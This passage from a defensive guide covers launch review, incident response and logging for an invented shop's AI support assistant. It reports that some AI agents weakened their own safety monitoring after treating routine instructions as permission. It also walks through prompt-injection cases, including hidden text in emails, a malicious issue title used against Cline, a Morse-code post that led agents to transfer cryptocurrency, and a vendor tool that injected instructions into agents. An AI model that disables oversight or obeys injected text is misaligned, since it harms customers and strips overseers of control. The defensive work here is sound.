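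The daily cap holds whatever the model does, but the total loss also depends on how long an attack goes unnoticed. Attackers began misusing an AI-assisted account-recovery tool at Instagram on 17 April 2026, and Instagram's owner, Meta, discovered this 44 days later, on 31 May, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). At $1,000 a day, the shop could lose $44,000 in that time and $365,000 in a year. The shop therefore also needs a monthly cap, say $10,000, after which staff release every refund by hand.

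A limit that users must set themselves protects only those who set it. In August 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched a service that lets AI agents trade from customers' accounts. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) notes that the service has no built-in loss limit and relies on users to control risk by setting limits on their subaccounts.

Judging by the worst case need not stop every launch, because the worst case includes only what the feature's accounts and tools permit, not every disaster someone can imagine. The map already records what they permit. Estimates of likelihood still help a team decide what to fix first and how much to spend on a filter.

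### Harm that no cap can limit

The shop can cap refunds, but it can't cap the harm from disclosed data in the same way. Limiting the assistant to 100 customer records a day would limit the number of people exposed, but not the harm to each person. If a customer is hiding from a violent former partner, disclosing their address could get someone killed. In the Instagram case, Meta cancelled the outstanding password-reset links and locked the affected accounts until their owners proved who they were. It could not take back any private messages the intruders had already read, and Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, says the company does not know what information, if any, the intruders accessed.

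False advice can be just as hard to undo. If the assistant tells a customer that a kettle with a damaged cable is safe to use, a correction may come too late.

For these cases, David C advises that a language model may be the wrong choice if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The shop can often keep the feature and remove the dangerous part, for instance by sending every safety question to a person. The shop should not build the assistant if it would be useless without access that the shop can't make safe.

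### How often real attackers use prompt injection

Most published reports of prompt injection are researchers' demonstrations, such as EchoLeak and the Rovo findings. Others describe attempts by real attackers or attacks with victims. The security company Proofpoint says in *Notes from Underground* that research and speculation have driven the vast majority of reporting so far.

In a study published in April 2026, Google looked for prompt injection attempts on the public web. Its staff searched for common attack phrases in an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, had a model sort the results, and then checked them by hand. They found mostly pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and instructions telling AI systems to stay away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete files, but none was sophisticated. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025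 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media, and the search could not cover private email, the channel that matters most to the invented shop.

Criminals are preparing to use email to attack AI assistants. Proofpoint found sellers on underground forums offering tools, from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. The invitations are the most worrying because a calendar can add one automatically, and an assistant may then read it without the user accepting anything. The tools were still experimental when Proofpoint reported on them in July 2026, and Underhill notes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that Proofpoint had not established that attackers were using them widely. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have had little reason to switch to these tools because deceiving people still works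 well.

A smaller number of attacks have had victims. On 9 February 2026 a researcher published a flaw in the way Cline, an AI coding tool, used a model to sort problem reports from the public. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) recounts that someone exploited it eight days later. The attacker reportedly put instructions in the title of a report, obtained the credentials for publishing Cline and released a version that installed another AI agent without asking. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline withdrew the release the same day and said it had found no evidence that user data was exposed. The eight-day gap matters most for a launch decision, because it means a team should not give itself 60 days to fix a flaw that someone has already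 published.

In May 2026, an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X that led two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The security company Giskard (2026) says about 80% of the money came back after holders of the currency tracked down the attacker.

The Instagram attackers asked the support assistant to send a reset link to an address of their own, and it did, so they hardly needed prompt injection. Meta says the assistant worked as intended and blames separate code that failed to check the address against the account. It reported that 20,225 people were affected. In its Nebraska letter, Meta calls that state's count an upper bound, since some owners may have reset their own passwords. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the attackers said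 their method failed on accounts with a second login step. So a limit in code protected those accounts despite the bug in the address check. A launch review should therefore test each code check it relies on. Meta has made repairing the address check a condition of relaunching the tool.

### What the Binance theft adds

The largest theft in which a company's own AI tool played a part is also the hardest to classify. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, sets out the account that Binance published on 3 November:

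1. In September a fake recruiter persuaded a Binance engineer to download an "assignment" containing malicious code onto a work computer.
2. On 20 October the attacker used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise the computers of two colleagues.
3. On one of them the attacker found a credential for deploying software.
4. On 29 October the attacker used it to run a program that emptied several of the exchange's wallets.

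Binance did not mention prompt injection in its account. Someone who controls an employee's computer may not need prompt injection, because the tool will treat them as the employee. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool had access to too much.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element of the attack. The other steps used a fake recruiter, malicious files, stolen credentials and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model". Binance's account supports this. Segal also calls the hack the first large incident to raise the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI, but that claim is harder to accept after the Instagram case. A company reviewing an internal assistant should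 work out both what a thief could do with one employee's login and what a hostile document could make the model do.

This evidence establishes that attackers are trying, but it doesn't give the shop a value for *p*. The known losses came to light partly because anyone could see the defaced Instagram accounts and the altered Cline release. A quiet leak from an in-house assistant might never become public.

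### Who accepts the remaining risk

The person who accepts a residual risk should be accountable for any loss and have the power to refuse the launch. At the invented shop, the head of customer service can accept the risk of $1,000 a day in improper refunds, because the money comes out of that department's budget. A director responsible for personal data should decide whether to accept the risk of disclosing customers' addresses. Neither the developers nor the reviewer should accept residual risks, because the developers want to ship and a reviewer who also accepts the risks has a reason to understate them.

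Customers will bear much of the harm from a leak, and nobody asks them before launch. The director should therefore consider how a leak would harm them as well as the company.

The written record needs enough detail for a stranger to reconstruct the decision a year later. It should contain:

- the exact versions of the model, system prompt and code, with the list of tools and data sources
- the worst-case loss for each action, with the calculation and the code limits it depends on
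- the test results, including the number of attempts and the kinds of attack the team did not try
- every open finding, with its dated condition
- the residual risk in plain words, with the name of the person who accepted it and the date when the acceptance expires
- the stages of release and the changes that will reopen the review.

At the shop, the entry for residual risk might read: "If someone tricks the assistant, it can pay out $1,000 a day in improper refunds, up to $10,000 a month, and can give customers wrong advice. The head of customer service accepts this risk until 30 June." If the head of customer service is reluctant to sign such a plain statement of the risk, the feature probably isn't ready.

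### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives a feature more users and more power only after it has worked at a smaller scale. The team should set the conditions for each step before the release starts, because disappointing results are easy to explain away afterwards.

| Stage at the invented shop | What the assistant may do | Go on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, two weeks | Answer emails that employees write, using dummy orders | Every forbidden tool call has failed | A forbidden call succeeds |
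| Read-only, four weeks | Draft replies to real customers for staff to send | Staff send 95% of drafts without correcting a fact | A draft contains another customer's data |
| 1% of customers, four weeks | Send replies, while staff still pay refunds | At most 1% of replies contain an error | Errors pass 3% |
| 10% of customers, four weeks | Pay refunds of up to $100 a day in total | Every payment follows the returns policy | One payment breaks it |
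| All customers | Pay refunds of up to $1,000 a day in total | | One payment breaks the policy |

If a reply discloses another customer's data at any stage, the shop should switch the assistant off instead of going back one step.

The model gets read access before write access because an attacker gains more from a model that can act. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint rates a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk, and an agent that can send email or process payments as a high-impact target. Read access can still leak data, as in EchoLeak, so during the read-only stage the shop has to block links and images in the drafts that staff see.

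Launching to a small group of customers exposes ordinary mistakes better than it exposes attacks. One per cent of the shop's customers would send about 50 emails a day, or 1,400 in four weeks. If 1% of the replies were wrong, staff who read them all would find about 14 errors. But if the shop receives 20 hostile emails a day in total, only about six would reach the assistant in those four weeks. An attacker may also wait until the assistant can pay refunds. A quiet month is therefore a poor reason to raise the refund cap, even if it gives the shop good reason to expect few wrong answers.

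### Changes that reopen the review

An approval lapses when the feature changes, just as test results do. Adam Gavish of Google's AI security team, in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), says that indirect injection is not a problem a company solves once before moving on. At least four kinds of change should reopen the review:

- A new model version requires a rerun of all the attacks and harmless tasks.
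- A new tool changes the worst case, so the team recalculates it and asks the risk owner to accept it again.
- A new data source requires an updated map and tests of the new channel.
- A new system prompt requires a run of the automated tests before it goes live.

Raising a cap or widening an account's permissions should count as adding a tool. So that the shop doesn't depend on someone remembering these rules, its release software can store a fingerprint of the approved prompt, settings and tool list, and block any version that doesn't match.

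That check cannot detect a change made by a supplier. In early December 2026 a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had begun to answer some ordinary queries with instructions for AI agents to provide the computer's login name, their task and the instructions they were working under. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. The developer did not provide the information, and The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had. A team that had classed this supplier's responses as trusted would have had to reopen its review even though its own code had not changed.

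### Whether reviews delay products

Product teams complain, with some reason, that security reviews delay launches. If a shop's review of its AI assistant needs three people for two weeks and starts when the product is finished, the launch moves back by at least two weeks. The shop also loses whatever the assistant would have saved in that time, and a competitor may launch first.

Defenders of reviews reply that late ones cause the longest delays. *The AI Feature Your CTO Funded* (tianpan.co) describes a feature that is funded in January, passes a light legal check as a prototype in March and reaches security reviewers in late July. They find serious problems on the first day, and the product slips by two quarters. The essay attributes the delay to the prototype, which settled the design before anyone reviewed it. The feature had whatever permissions the prototype's account happened to have,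 and it used the provider whose software the developer had tried first.

That explanation is plausible, and the shop's redesign fits it. Separating the model that reads emails from the code that pays refunds takes an afternoon when the product is still a sketch, but could take months once it is finished. However, the essay's timeline is illustrative and not based on data, and the complaint that reviews take time is not a measure of how much time they take overall. Even a comparison of real projects could mislead, because teams that invite reviewers early may be better organised in other ways. A company can collect better evidence from its own projects by recording when each review began, which findings forced a rebuild and how many weeks each rebuild took.

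## How the incident-response plan differs from an ordinary software plan

A company that accepts a residual risk at launch has to expect an attack or error to do harm eventually. Its incident-response plan specifies in advance who will act, what they may switch off and whom they will call. Most software companies already have such a plan, written for stolen passwords, malware and repairable flaws. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Playbook Breaks* that traditional plans rely on predictable behaviour, flaws that developers can patch, and evidence in familiar places. An AI feature may behave unpredictably, have flaws that developers can't patch, and leave no evidence in the usual places.

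| With ordinary software | With an AI feature | What the plan needs |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker usually has to break in | An attacker may only have to send an email | A definition of an incident based on harm |
| The company can cancel stolen credentials | The feature does the damage with its own valid credentials | Authority to remove single permissions |
| Evidence sits in system logs and files | Much of the evidence is text | Safe ways to read and analyse hostile text |
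| Engineers can usually reproduce a fault | The same input may give a different output | Conclusions based on records, not on reruns |
| A patch removes the flaw | There may be no patch | A rule for closing the incident without one |
| A restart or a backup restores a clean state | Harmful instructions can survive in memory or documents | A list of saved text and who can clear it |
| The company can inspect and repair its own code | The model belongs to a provider, who can change it | Contract terms and an emergency contact |
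| A security incident has an attacker | A model can do harm with no attacker at all | The same opening steps whatever the cause |

### Attacks without a break-in

Security teams usually watch for malicious programs, strange logins and unusual network traffic, but a prompt injection may produce none of them. Meghnagi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who manipulates a chatbot into revealing another user's data. On the network, this looks like an ordinary successful request. The plan therefore has to define an incident by its result, such as a reply that contains another user's address.

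Customers will often see that result before the company does. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends giving outsiders ways to report problems. ("Super intelligence" is the term US agencies now use for AI.) The invented shop could easily get this wrong, because a customer who received someone else's address would complain to the support desk, where the assistant reads the mail. The shop needs a second email address that only people read, which its code can add to the end of every reply.

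When a thief steals an employee's password, the company locks the thief out by cancelling it. Cancelling the password of a shop's AI assistant would achieve little against hostile emails, because the shop would have to issue a new one and the next email would reach the same model. Staff need to be able to remove one permission at a time, so that they can disable the assistant's refund tool but still let it look up delivery dates. They should still replace any key the model may have revealed.

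The use of valid credentials also affects how a team estimates the damage. Meghnagi and colleagues advise asking what the attacker could have reached from the compromised session, as well as what the attacker did. The map from the security review shows what was reachable, so the plan should include an up-to-date copy.

### Evidence that is text and may not repeat

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) advises investigators to study the text users typed, along with the usual logs and network traffic. In the invented shop, that text is customers' emails, so the plan has to name who may read them.

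An attacker's text can also do harm during the investigation. If an analyst pastes the attacker's email into an AI assistant for a summary, the assistant may follow instructions in the email. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that attackers can target AI tools used in investigations and suggests running them in isolation. Meghnagi and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which a model's safety training makes it refuse to examine the attack. They recommend arranging access to an alternative in advance, such as an open model in an isolated environment.

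Engineers confirm most software faults by making them happen again. That is unreliable here because the model's output varies. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time and an engineer resends it five times. The chance that every attempt fails is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

An engineer who called it a false alarm would be wrong more often than not. A 95% chance of at least one success would require 29 independent attempts. The plan should therefore tell responders to rely on what the feature recorded at the time. CoSAI gives the same reason for preserving the model's raw output.

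### No patch and no clean restart

Meghnagi and colleagues list several alternatives to a patch for an AI feature, including tighter permissions, a stricter system prompt, further training and a newer model. Any of them can alter behaviour that seems unrelated to the attack. The preliminary draft of NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) likewise warns that even small changes to an AI system may bring unforeseeable risks.

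During an incident, removing a permission is safer than rewriting the system prompt. The shop in our example knows what will happen if its code stops accepting refund requests. A hurried addition to the prompt might stop the attack, do nothing or make the assistant refuse honest customers. The plan can let the on-call engineer remove permissions but require a full run of the automated tests before a prompt change. It should also state when an incident is over. A reasonable rule is that it ends once the team has removed the hostile text, limited the harm in code and asked the risk owner to accept the remaining risk.

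Restarting the feature may not help either, because hostile instructions can remain in saved notes or in documents the model retrieves. CoSAI's framework includes separate response procedures for attacks on memory and retrieval. Restoring a backup could even make matters worse. If the first version of the shop's assistant saved a hostile note three weeks ago, last night's backup contains it too. The redesigned assistant saves no free text, but the shop's backups would still include delivery instructions written by customers.

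NIST's draft recommends restoring stable backups of the model, which suits a company that runs its own model. A shop that rents one can restore its system prompt, settings and documents, but it can't restore the model and has to ask the provider about any changes to it.

### Harm without an attacker

OWASP describes a case in which Air Canada's customer-service chatbot gave a passenger incorrect information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger, although nobody had attacked the chatbot. A response plan that starts only when someone suspects an attack would not have covered this error.

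Agents can also take harmful actions that nobody requested. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Unauthorised payments can qualify. The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker gave the instruction.

The distinction is useful in a later inquiry, but responders can rarely make it at the start. When the invented shop sees a series of undeserved refunds, the cause could be a hostile email, a mistake by the model or a bug in the code that checks orders. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) sorts AI incidents into similar groups: someone attacks the AI, someone misuses the AI or its data, or the AI breaks. If each group had its own team and opening steps, the shop would lose time deciding which team to call. It can stop the refunds first and classify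 the incident afterwards.

### What the guides add to the established lifecycle

The usual starting point is NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, now in its third revision. It covers much the same work as the six phases described earlier, but organises it around the functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A company governs its security, identifies its assets and protects them before an incident, then detects the incident, responds and recovers. It uses what it learns to improve all of these functions. OWASP, CoSAI and NIST's draft on AI each build on this structure.

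OWASP published its guide on 28 July 2025 for security staff who may know little about AI. It has separate chapters on attacks against AI systems, supply chains and outside model providers. Its most practical addition is a severity rating. A team gives separate scores from 1 to 4 for the incident's effect on the AI's functioning, on data, on availability, and on reputation and finance, and for the effort needed to repair it. The highest score becomes the overall rating, so a leak rated 4 makes the whole incident critical even if no money is missing. For the invented shop, a low refund total would not lower the rating of an incident that also disclosed an address.

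For a critical incident, OWASP gives example targets of under 15 minutes to begin containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. The containment target is demanding but sensible, because at 5,000 emails a day the shop's assistant handles about 52 in 15 minutes. The four-hour target is harder to interpret because the model will still be vulnerable to prompt injection afterwards. The shop could count the cause as removed once it has cleared the hostile text and closed the route the attack used.

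OWASP also defines an AI incident broadly, to include any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to an unintended or harmful outcome. If 1% of the shop's replies contained an error, it would have 50 incidents a day under this definition, so its severity scale has to separate those that need an apology from those that need a response team. NIST, NSA and CISA suggest also recording near-misses, which they define as events that could foreseeably have become control incidents. The shop could extend this to attacks by logging every improper refund request that its code rejected.

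CoSAI's framework, dated 27 October 2025, goes furthest in matching the response to how a feature works. Under it, responders reset the memory of an assistant that has one, quarantine the sources of an assistant that uses retrieval, and disable an agent's tools. The framework also includes a table of responsibilities and ready-made procedures for six kinds of attack. Some of its advice, such as retraining the model or keeping copies of its weights (the numbers that training produces), assumes that the company owns its model.

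NIST's draft is the one most likely to lend authority to a budget request, so its exact scope matters. It groups its advice under three headings: Secure, for protecting AI systems; Defend, for using AI in cyber defence; and Thwart, for resisting attackers who use AI. Its call to "define conditions for disabling AI autonomy" appears under Defend, so it concerns a security team's own AI tools. In the corresponding entry under Secure, NIST says only that standard practices apply, but elsewhere under that heading it recommends procedures for reducing a model's access to data, tools or networks during an incident.

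The advice on autonomy is still worth borrowing for a product. At the invented shop, disabling autonomy could mean that the assistant keeps drafting replies but staff send them and pay any refunds. The shop could set these conditions:

- The day's refunds reach $1,000 before noon.
- Code rejects 20 refund requests within an hour because the orders belong to other people.
- The provider changes the model without notice.

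Code can act on the first two automatically. If a reply contains another customer's data, staff should switch the assistant off completely, as the launch conditions require.

NIST has not finished the draft, which it published on 16 December 2025 and opened for comment until 30 January 2026. Participants at a January workshop called for consistent terms and more specific guidance (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). NIST held three further online sessions in April and May, and had planned to release an initial public draft as the next version in 2026. In mid-November, the project page, now headed NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no newer draft. A company can use the ideas now, but it should not describe them as a finished NIST standard.

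The underlying lifecycle may also change. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) lists updating SP 800-61 as an area for future work. A plan written this winter should include a date for checking it against the new texts.

### One plan or two

OWASP argues that a generic cyber-incident plan is often insufficient for AI because the attacks are unusual and recovery is complicated. CoSAI says a specialised framework is necessary. A separate plan also helps an engineer woken at night, who can find the right page faster in a short document about the assistant than in a long one about everything the company runs.

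Meghnagi and colleagues, however, advise companies to extend their existing plans instead of starting again. AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* also tells responders to keep following the ordinary guide and consider some additional elements. Much of the supposedly new work is already familiar. Banks have long dealt with fraudsters who use valid accounts, and companies that rent software already depend on someone else to repair it. According to NIST's draft, AI incidents can move faster than people, but the methods of containing them remain the same.

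An incident can also fall under both plans. The Binance theft began on an engineer's infected computer and continued through an internal AI tool. With separate plans, a company might have had two people in charge, each waiting for the other to act on the part they shared.

OWASP describes its guide as a complement to existing processes, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Most companies would do best with one plan, one person in charge and one severity scale, plus a short appendix for each AI feature. The invented shop's appendix could fit on four pages: the map, the worst-case losses, the permissions staff can remove, and the contacts. It would also include brief instructions for handling a hostile email, a wave of wrong answers and a failure at the provider.

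A separate team makes more sense in a very large company. OWASP suggests a group of five to seven people with overlapping roles for companies with fewer than 200 employees, and a dedicated AI response capability for those with more than 2,000. Even with a separate team, one commander should be able to direct both the AI specialists and everyone else responding.

### Who declares an incident and who may switch the feature off

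Meghnagi and colleagues list at least four natural owners of an AI incident: the security operations team, the AI platform team, the application's owner, and the privacy or legal office. They warn that without clear roles, no one responds. CoSAI offers an example table that companies can adapt. In it, the responsible person does the work, the accountable person answers for it, and others advise or are kept informed.

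| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Technical investigation | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| External communications | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
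| Report afterwards | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

The table is a good start, but it leaves gaps that would matter at the invented shop. The engineer declares an incident but the commander is accountable for the decision, so it is unclear whether the engineer may go ahead if the commander is asleep. Legal staff must give advice on taking the model offline, but the table does not specify whether the engineer must wait for that advice. The table has no column for the provider, the product owner or the support staff, who would probably hear the first complaint. It has a row for taking the whole model offline, but none for removing a single tool or turning the feature back on.

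The shop could fill those gaps with its own table.

| Decision at the invented shop | Who may take it | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Any engineer or support lead on duty | The commander may lower the rating later |
| Stop refunds | Either of the same two people, alone | They tell the commander within 15 minutes |
| Switch off the assistant | Either of the same two people, alone | They tell the commander and the head of customer service |
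| Change the system prompt or model version | The commander | A model specialist advises and the tests must pass |
| Turn anything back on | The risk owner named in the launch record | The commander advises |
| Contact customers | The director responsible for personal data | Legal and communications staff advise |

The plan makes it easier to switch the assistant off than to switch it on again, because stopping it needlessly does much less harm than stopping it too late. If the engineer stops the assistant needlessly at midnight, at most about 1,700 emails wait until eight in the morning, assuming they arrive evenly around the clock. If the engineer waits for permission while the assistant discloses addresses, nobody can undo the disclosure. The plan should promise that staff will not be criticized for a false alarm, or they will hesitate to stop the assistant.

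The on-call engineer can stop the harm without a model specialist, but a specialist is useful when the team has to explain it. The plan could require calling the specialist when the records do not account for what the assistant did, when an attack works only sometimes, when hostile text may have spread into saved material, or before anyone changes the prompt or model. OWASP lists nine specialist roles, including an analyst for prompt injection, and allows one person to fill several roles or a company to use outside advisers. At the shop, the specialist might be the engineer who built the assistant, with an outside consultant as a deputy.

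### What to agree with the provider before launch

CoSAI divides the work between the providers of AI models and services and the companies that build on them. Providers are responsible for the model's basic robustness and safety training, the computers that run it and its standard safeguards. The companies control the prompts and other input, add their own filters, monitor compliance and detect incidents. The shop in our example therefore can't expect its provider to notice a fraudulent refund, because to the provider it looks like any other tool call.

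The division is less clear when neither side knows the cause. If the assistant starts making false promises on a Friday afternoon, the shop may suspect a change to the model and the provider may suspect the shop's prompt. NIST's November bulletin lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work, so for now the contract has to settle them. The shop should try to secure these terms:

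- an emergency contact who answers at any hour, with a maximum response time
- notice of security incidents at the provider that could affect the shop, within a stated number of hours
- notice before the provider changes or withdraws a model, and the right to stay on a fixed version while the shop tests the new one
- preservation of the provider's records on request, and access to those about the shop's own traffic
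- a way to suspend the shop's access keys or cap its spending within minutes
- permission to share what the provider reveals with customers, regulators and outside investigators
- permission to run attack tests, so that the provider does not mistake a rehearsal for misuse and close the account.

OWASP advises large organisations to sign agreements with cloud providers for isolating a model quickly. A small shop will probably have to accept standard terms, but it can check what they omit and prepare for it. If the provider doesn't promise records, the shop has to keep its own. If the provider offers no emergency contact, the shop must be able to stop every harmful action without the provider's help. A second provider can keep the service running, but only if the shop has already tested its assistant on that provider's model. Sending all mail to the human queue is slower but doesn't need that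 testing.

### Rehearsing the plan

A rehearsal shows whether the people listed in the tables can do their parts of the plan. They can talk through an invented incident together in a tabletop exercise, or carry out the steps on a test copy of the system in a technical drill. CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises with changing scenarios, and Meghnagi and colleagues suggest starting with an indirect prompt injection that steals data through retrieval.

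The scenario for the invented shop should involve a problem that the redesigned controls don't stop, or the discussion will end quickly. For example, a software release on Friday might have broken the check that an order belongs to the signed-in customer, and someone noticed. The facilitator knows this and reveals it in stages.

| Minute | What the facilitator reveals | What the group has to decide |
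|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is 2:10 on Saturday morning and refunds have already reached the daily cap | Whether this is an incident, and who declares it |
| 10 | A customer writes that the shop sent her a stranger's address | Whether to switch the assistant off |
| 20 | An engineer resends one suspicious email to the test copy and nothing happens | Whether that rules out an attack |
| 30 | The records show 40 replies containing other people's addresses | Whom to wake, and how to find every customer affected |
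| 45 | The provider announces that it updated the model on Friday afternoon | How to tell which change caused the harm |
| 60 | The head of customer service wants the assistant back by eight | What evidence would justify restarting it |

The group should include the on-call engineer, a support lead, the head of customer service, the director responsible for personal data, and someone from communications. One person plays the provider and answers as slowly as the contract allows. The usual commander should sit out the first half hour so that the group can see whether the deputy knows they have that role. Another person takes notes and tracks the time.

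The note-taker records how long the group needs to declare an incident, decide to stop the refunds, decide to switch off the assistant, reach the provider and agree on a first message to customers. The note-taker should also record how many people the engineer consulted before acting. These times cover only decisions, because saying "I'd turn it off" is quicker than doing it, so a technical drill has to measure how long the shutdown takes. The engineer disables the refund tool on the test copy, at night and from home, and the clock stops only when a refund request sent directly to the tool fails. The shop can then compare the combined time with its 15-minute target.

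Suppose the group takes 22 minutes to switch off the assistant because the engineer waited for a lawyer to call back. The shop's table already gives the engineer authority to switch it off, so the engineer either had not read the table or did not believe it. The commander can settle this in a conversation the same day and repeat that part of the exercise a week later. The next full rehearsal should have a different cause, perhaps a model update that makes the assistant promise refunds after the deadline, so that the group learns not to assume every incident is an attack.

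## Logs, alerts and off switches to build before launch

In the rehearsal, the group could find the 40 leaked addresses only because the assistant kept logs, and could stop refunds only because someone had built an off switch. A log that begins after an attack can't show how the attack started. The reviewer should treat a missing log field or an untested switch as a finding, just like an account with too much access.

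### What one log entry should hold

An investigator needs to be able to trace a single request through what the model read, what it wrote and what the code did next. CoSAI lists fields to record for this purpose, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, has a similar list. The table adapts both lists to the redesigned shop, with an invented entry for one email that asks for a refund.

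| Field | Question it answers | Entry for one email |
|---|---|---|
| Linking identifier | Which records belong to this request? | R-48213, repeated in every system the request touched |
| Time | In what order did things happen? | 14 March: email read at 02:10:31, refund refused at 02:10:33, reply sent at 02:10:36 |
| Identity | For whom did the feature act, and through which account? | Customer 7719, signed in; the assistant's own account |
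| Model version and settings | Which model produced the output? | The exact version of the reading and writing models, with every setting |
| Full prompt | What did the model read? | System prompt 31 and the whole email, including a line in white text: "My order number is 60412" |
| Retrieved documents | Which documents reached the model, and in which version? | Returns policy, version 12 |
| Memory reads and writes | Did an earlier session affect this one, and could this one affect a later one? | Read: language, English. Wrote: nothing |
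| Raw output | What did the model write before any code changed it? | Reader: order 60412, "refund, damaged item". Writer: the full text of the reply |
| Tool calls with arguments and results | What did the feature try to do, and what happened? | Refund of $50 on order 60412, refused because the order belongs to customer 3305 |

An investigator who had only the tool call would see a refused refund and might assume that the customer had mistyped an order number. An employee who opened the email would not see the white text, but the full prompt includes it, and the raw output confirms that the reading model used the hidden number. The system prompt and returns policy are the same for thousands of requests, so the shop can store each version once and log only the version number, as long as it keeps the old versions.

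The shop has to log each original output before the code cleans it, because a rerun may give a different one. If the code deletes links from replies and the log contains only the cleaned text, there will be no record of an attempt to send data out through a link.

The Isle of Man centre also recommends recording whether a person approved each tool call, how much data came back and where the output appeared. In EchoLeak, data leaked when a chat window displayed an image. A separate log should cover changes to permissions, connectors, prompts and models. In the rehearsal, the team would need that log to determine whether the software release or the model update came before the first leak.

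Standard logging software may leave out the most useful fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, part of a widely used open standard for logs, recommends recording the model's name and token count but marks the messages sent to the model as "Opt-In". A team that accepts the defaults could find during an incident that it logged the length of a hostile email but not its text.

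### Keeping the feature away from its own records

Ordinary code should write the log, in storage that the feature's account can add to but cannot edit or erase. Otherwise an attacker who fools the model might get it to delete the evidence. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists tampering with telemetry, the data a running system reports about itself, as a type of attack. AI agents can also interfere with monitoring when there is no attacker. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an October report from OpenAI about agents that weakened safety monitoring after taking routine coding instructions as permission.

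A reviewer can test the protection by using the feature's credentials to try to change one log entry and delete another. Both attempts should fail. The shop should also compare its log every day with records that the assistant doesn't write. If the mail server shows 5,000 replies and the log has 4,990, somebody needs to find out what happened to the other ten.

The team must also decide what the feature does when logging fails. The shop could refuse any refund it cannot record but let the assistant keep drafting replies. Logging software can also cause an outage. On 11 December 2024, a rollout of new telemetry at OpenAI degraded or disabled all its services for more than four hours. New logging therefore needs a staged release, like any other change.

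### Full records and customers' privacy

In 60 days the shop's log would collect 300,000 emails containing customers' addresses, complaints and sometimes health details. A thief who copied the log would get far more than the assistant could leak in one reply. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* requires any tool that captures prompts to let its users turn capture off, and gives privacy as one reason. But turning it off can also harm privacy, because the company may then be unable to tell customers whether an attacker saw their data.

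The usual compromises all cost the investigator something.

| Option | How it protects customers | What the investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | A thief finds only recent text | Attacks that nobody discovers before the deletion date |
| Restricted access | Few employees can read the emails, and the system records each viewing | Time, if nobody with access is on duty |
| Redaction | Software removes names, card numbers and other personal details | Details that identify a victim or attacker |
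| A hash in place of the text | The log contains no readable email | The wording of an unfamiliar attack |
| Longer storage for flagged sessions | The shop deletes most text early | Attacks that nobody flagged |

Where full prompts are too sensitive to keep, the Isle of Man centre suggests storing a hash, a short code calculated from the text, along with details such as the time, user and model. If the shop finds a hostile email elsewhere, it can search for the matching hash and count how many copies arrived. The search will miss any copy that differs by even one character, because its hash will be different. The shop also can't work backwards from a hash to an email it has never seen, so hashes are little help in explaining a new attack.

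CoSAI advises teams to set their retention goals when they design the system. Thirty days may be too short. The Instagram attack went unnoticed for 44 days, so with a 30-day limit, the company would have deleted the first two weeks of evidence before anyone discovered the attack. Keeping flagged sessions for longer wouldn't have helped, because nobody had flagged the attacker's sessions.

The shop could keep full text for 60 days, the text of flagged sessions until the post-incident review closes, and the other fields for a year. Its privacy lawyer should approve these periods, since many countries limit how long a company may keep personal data. Card numbers and passwords should never enter the log. Code can replace each name and address with a consistent label, such as "address 3305", and store the key separately with tighter access controls. An investigator could then see that a reply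 to customer 7719 contained customer 3305's address without reading the address. Redaction software will miss some details, so the shop still has to restrict who can open the log.

### Which signals deserve an alert

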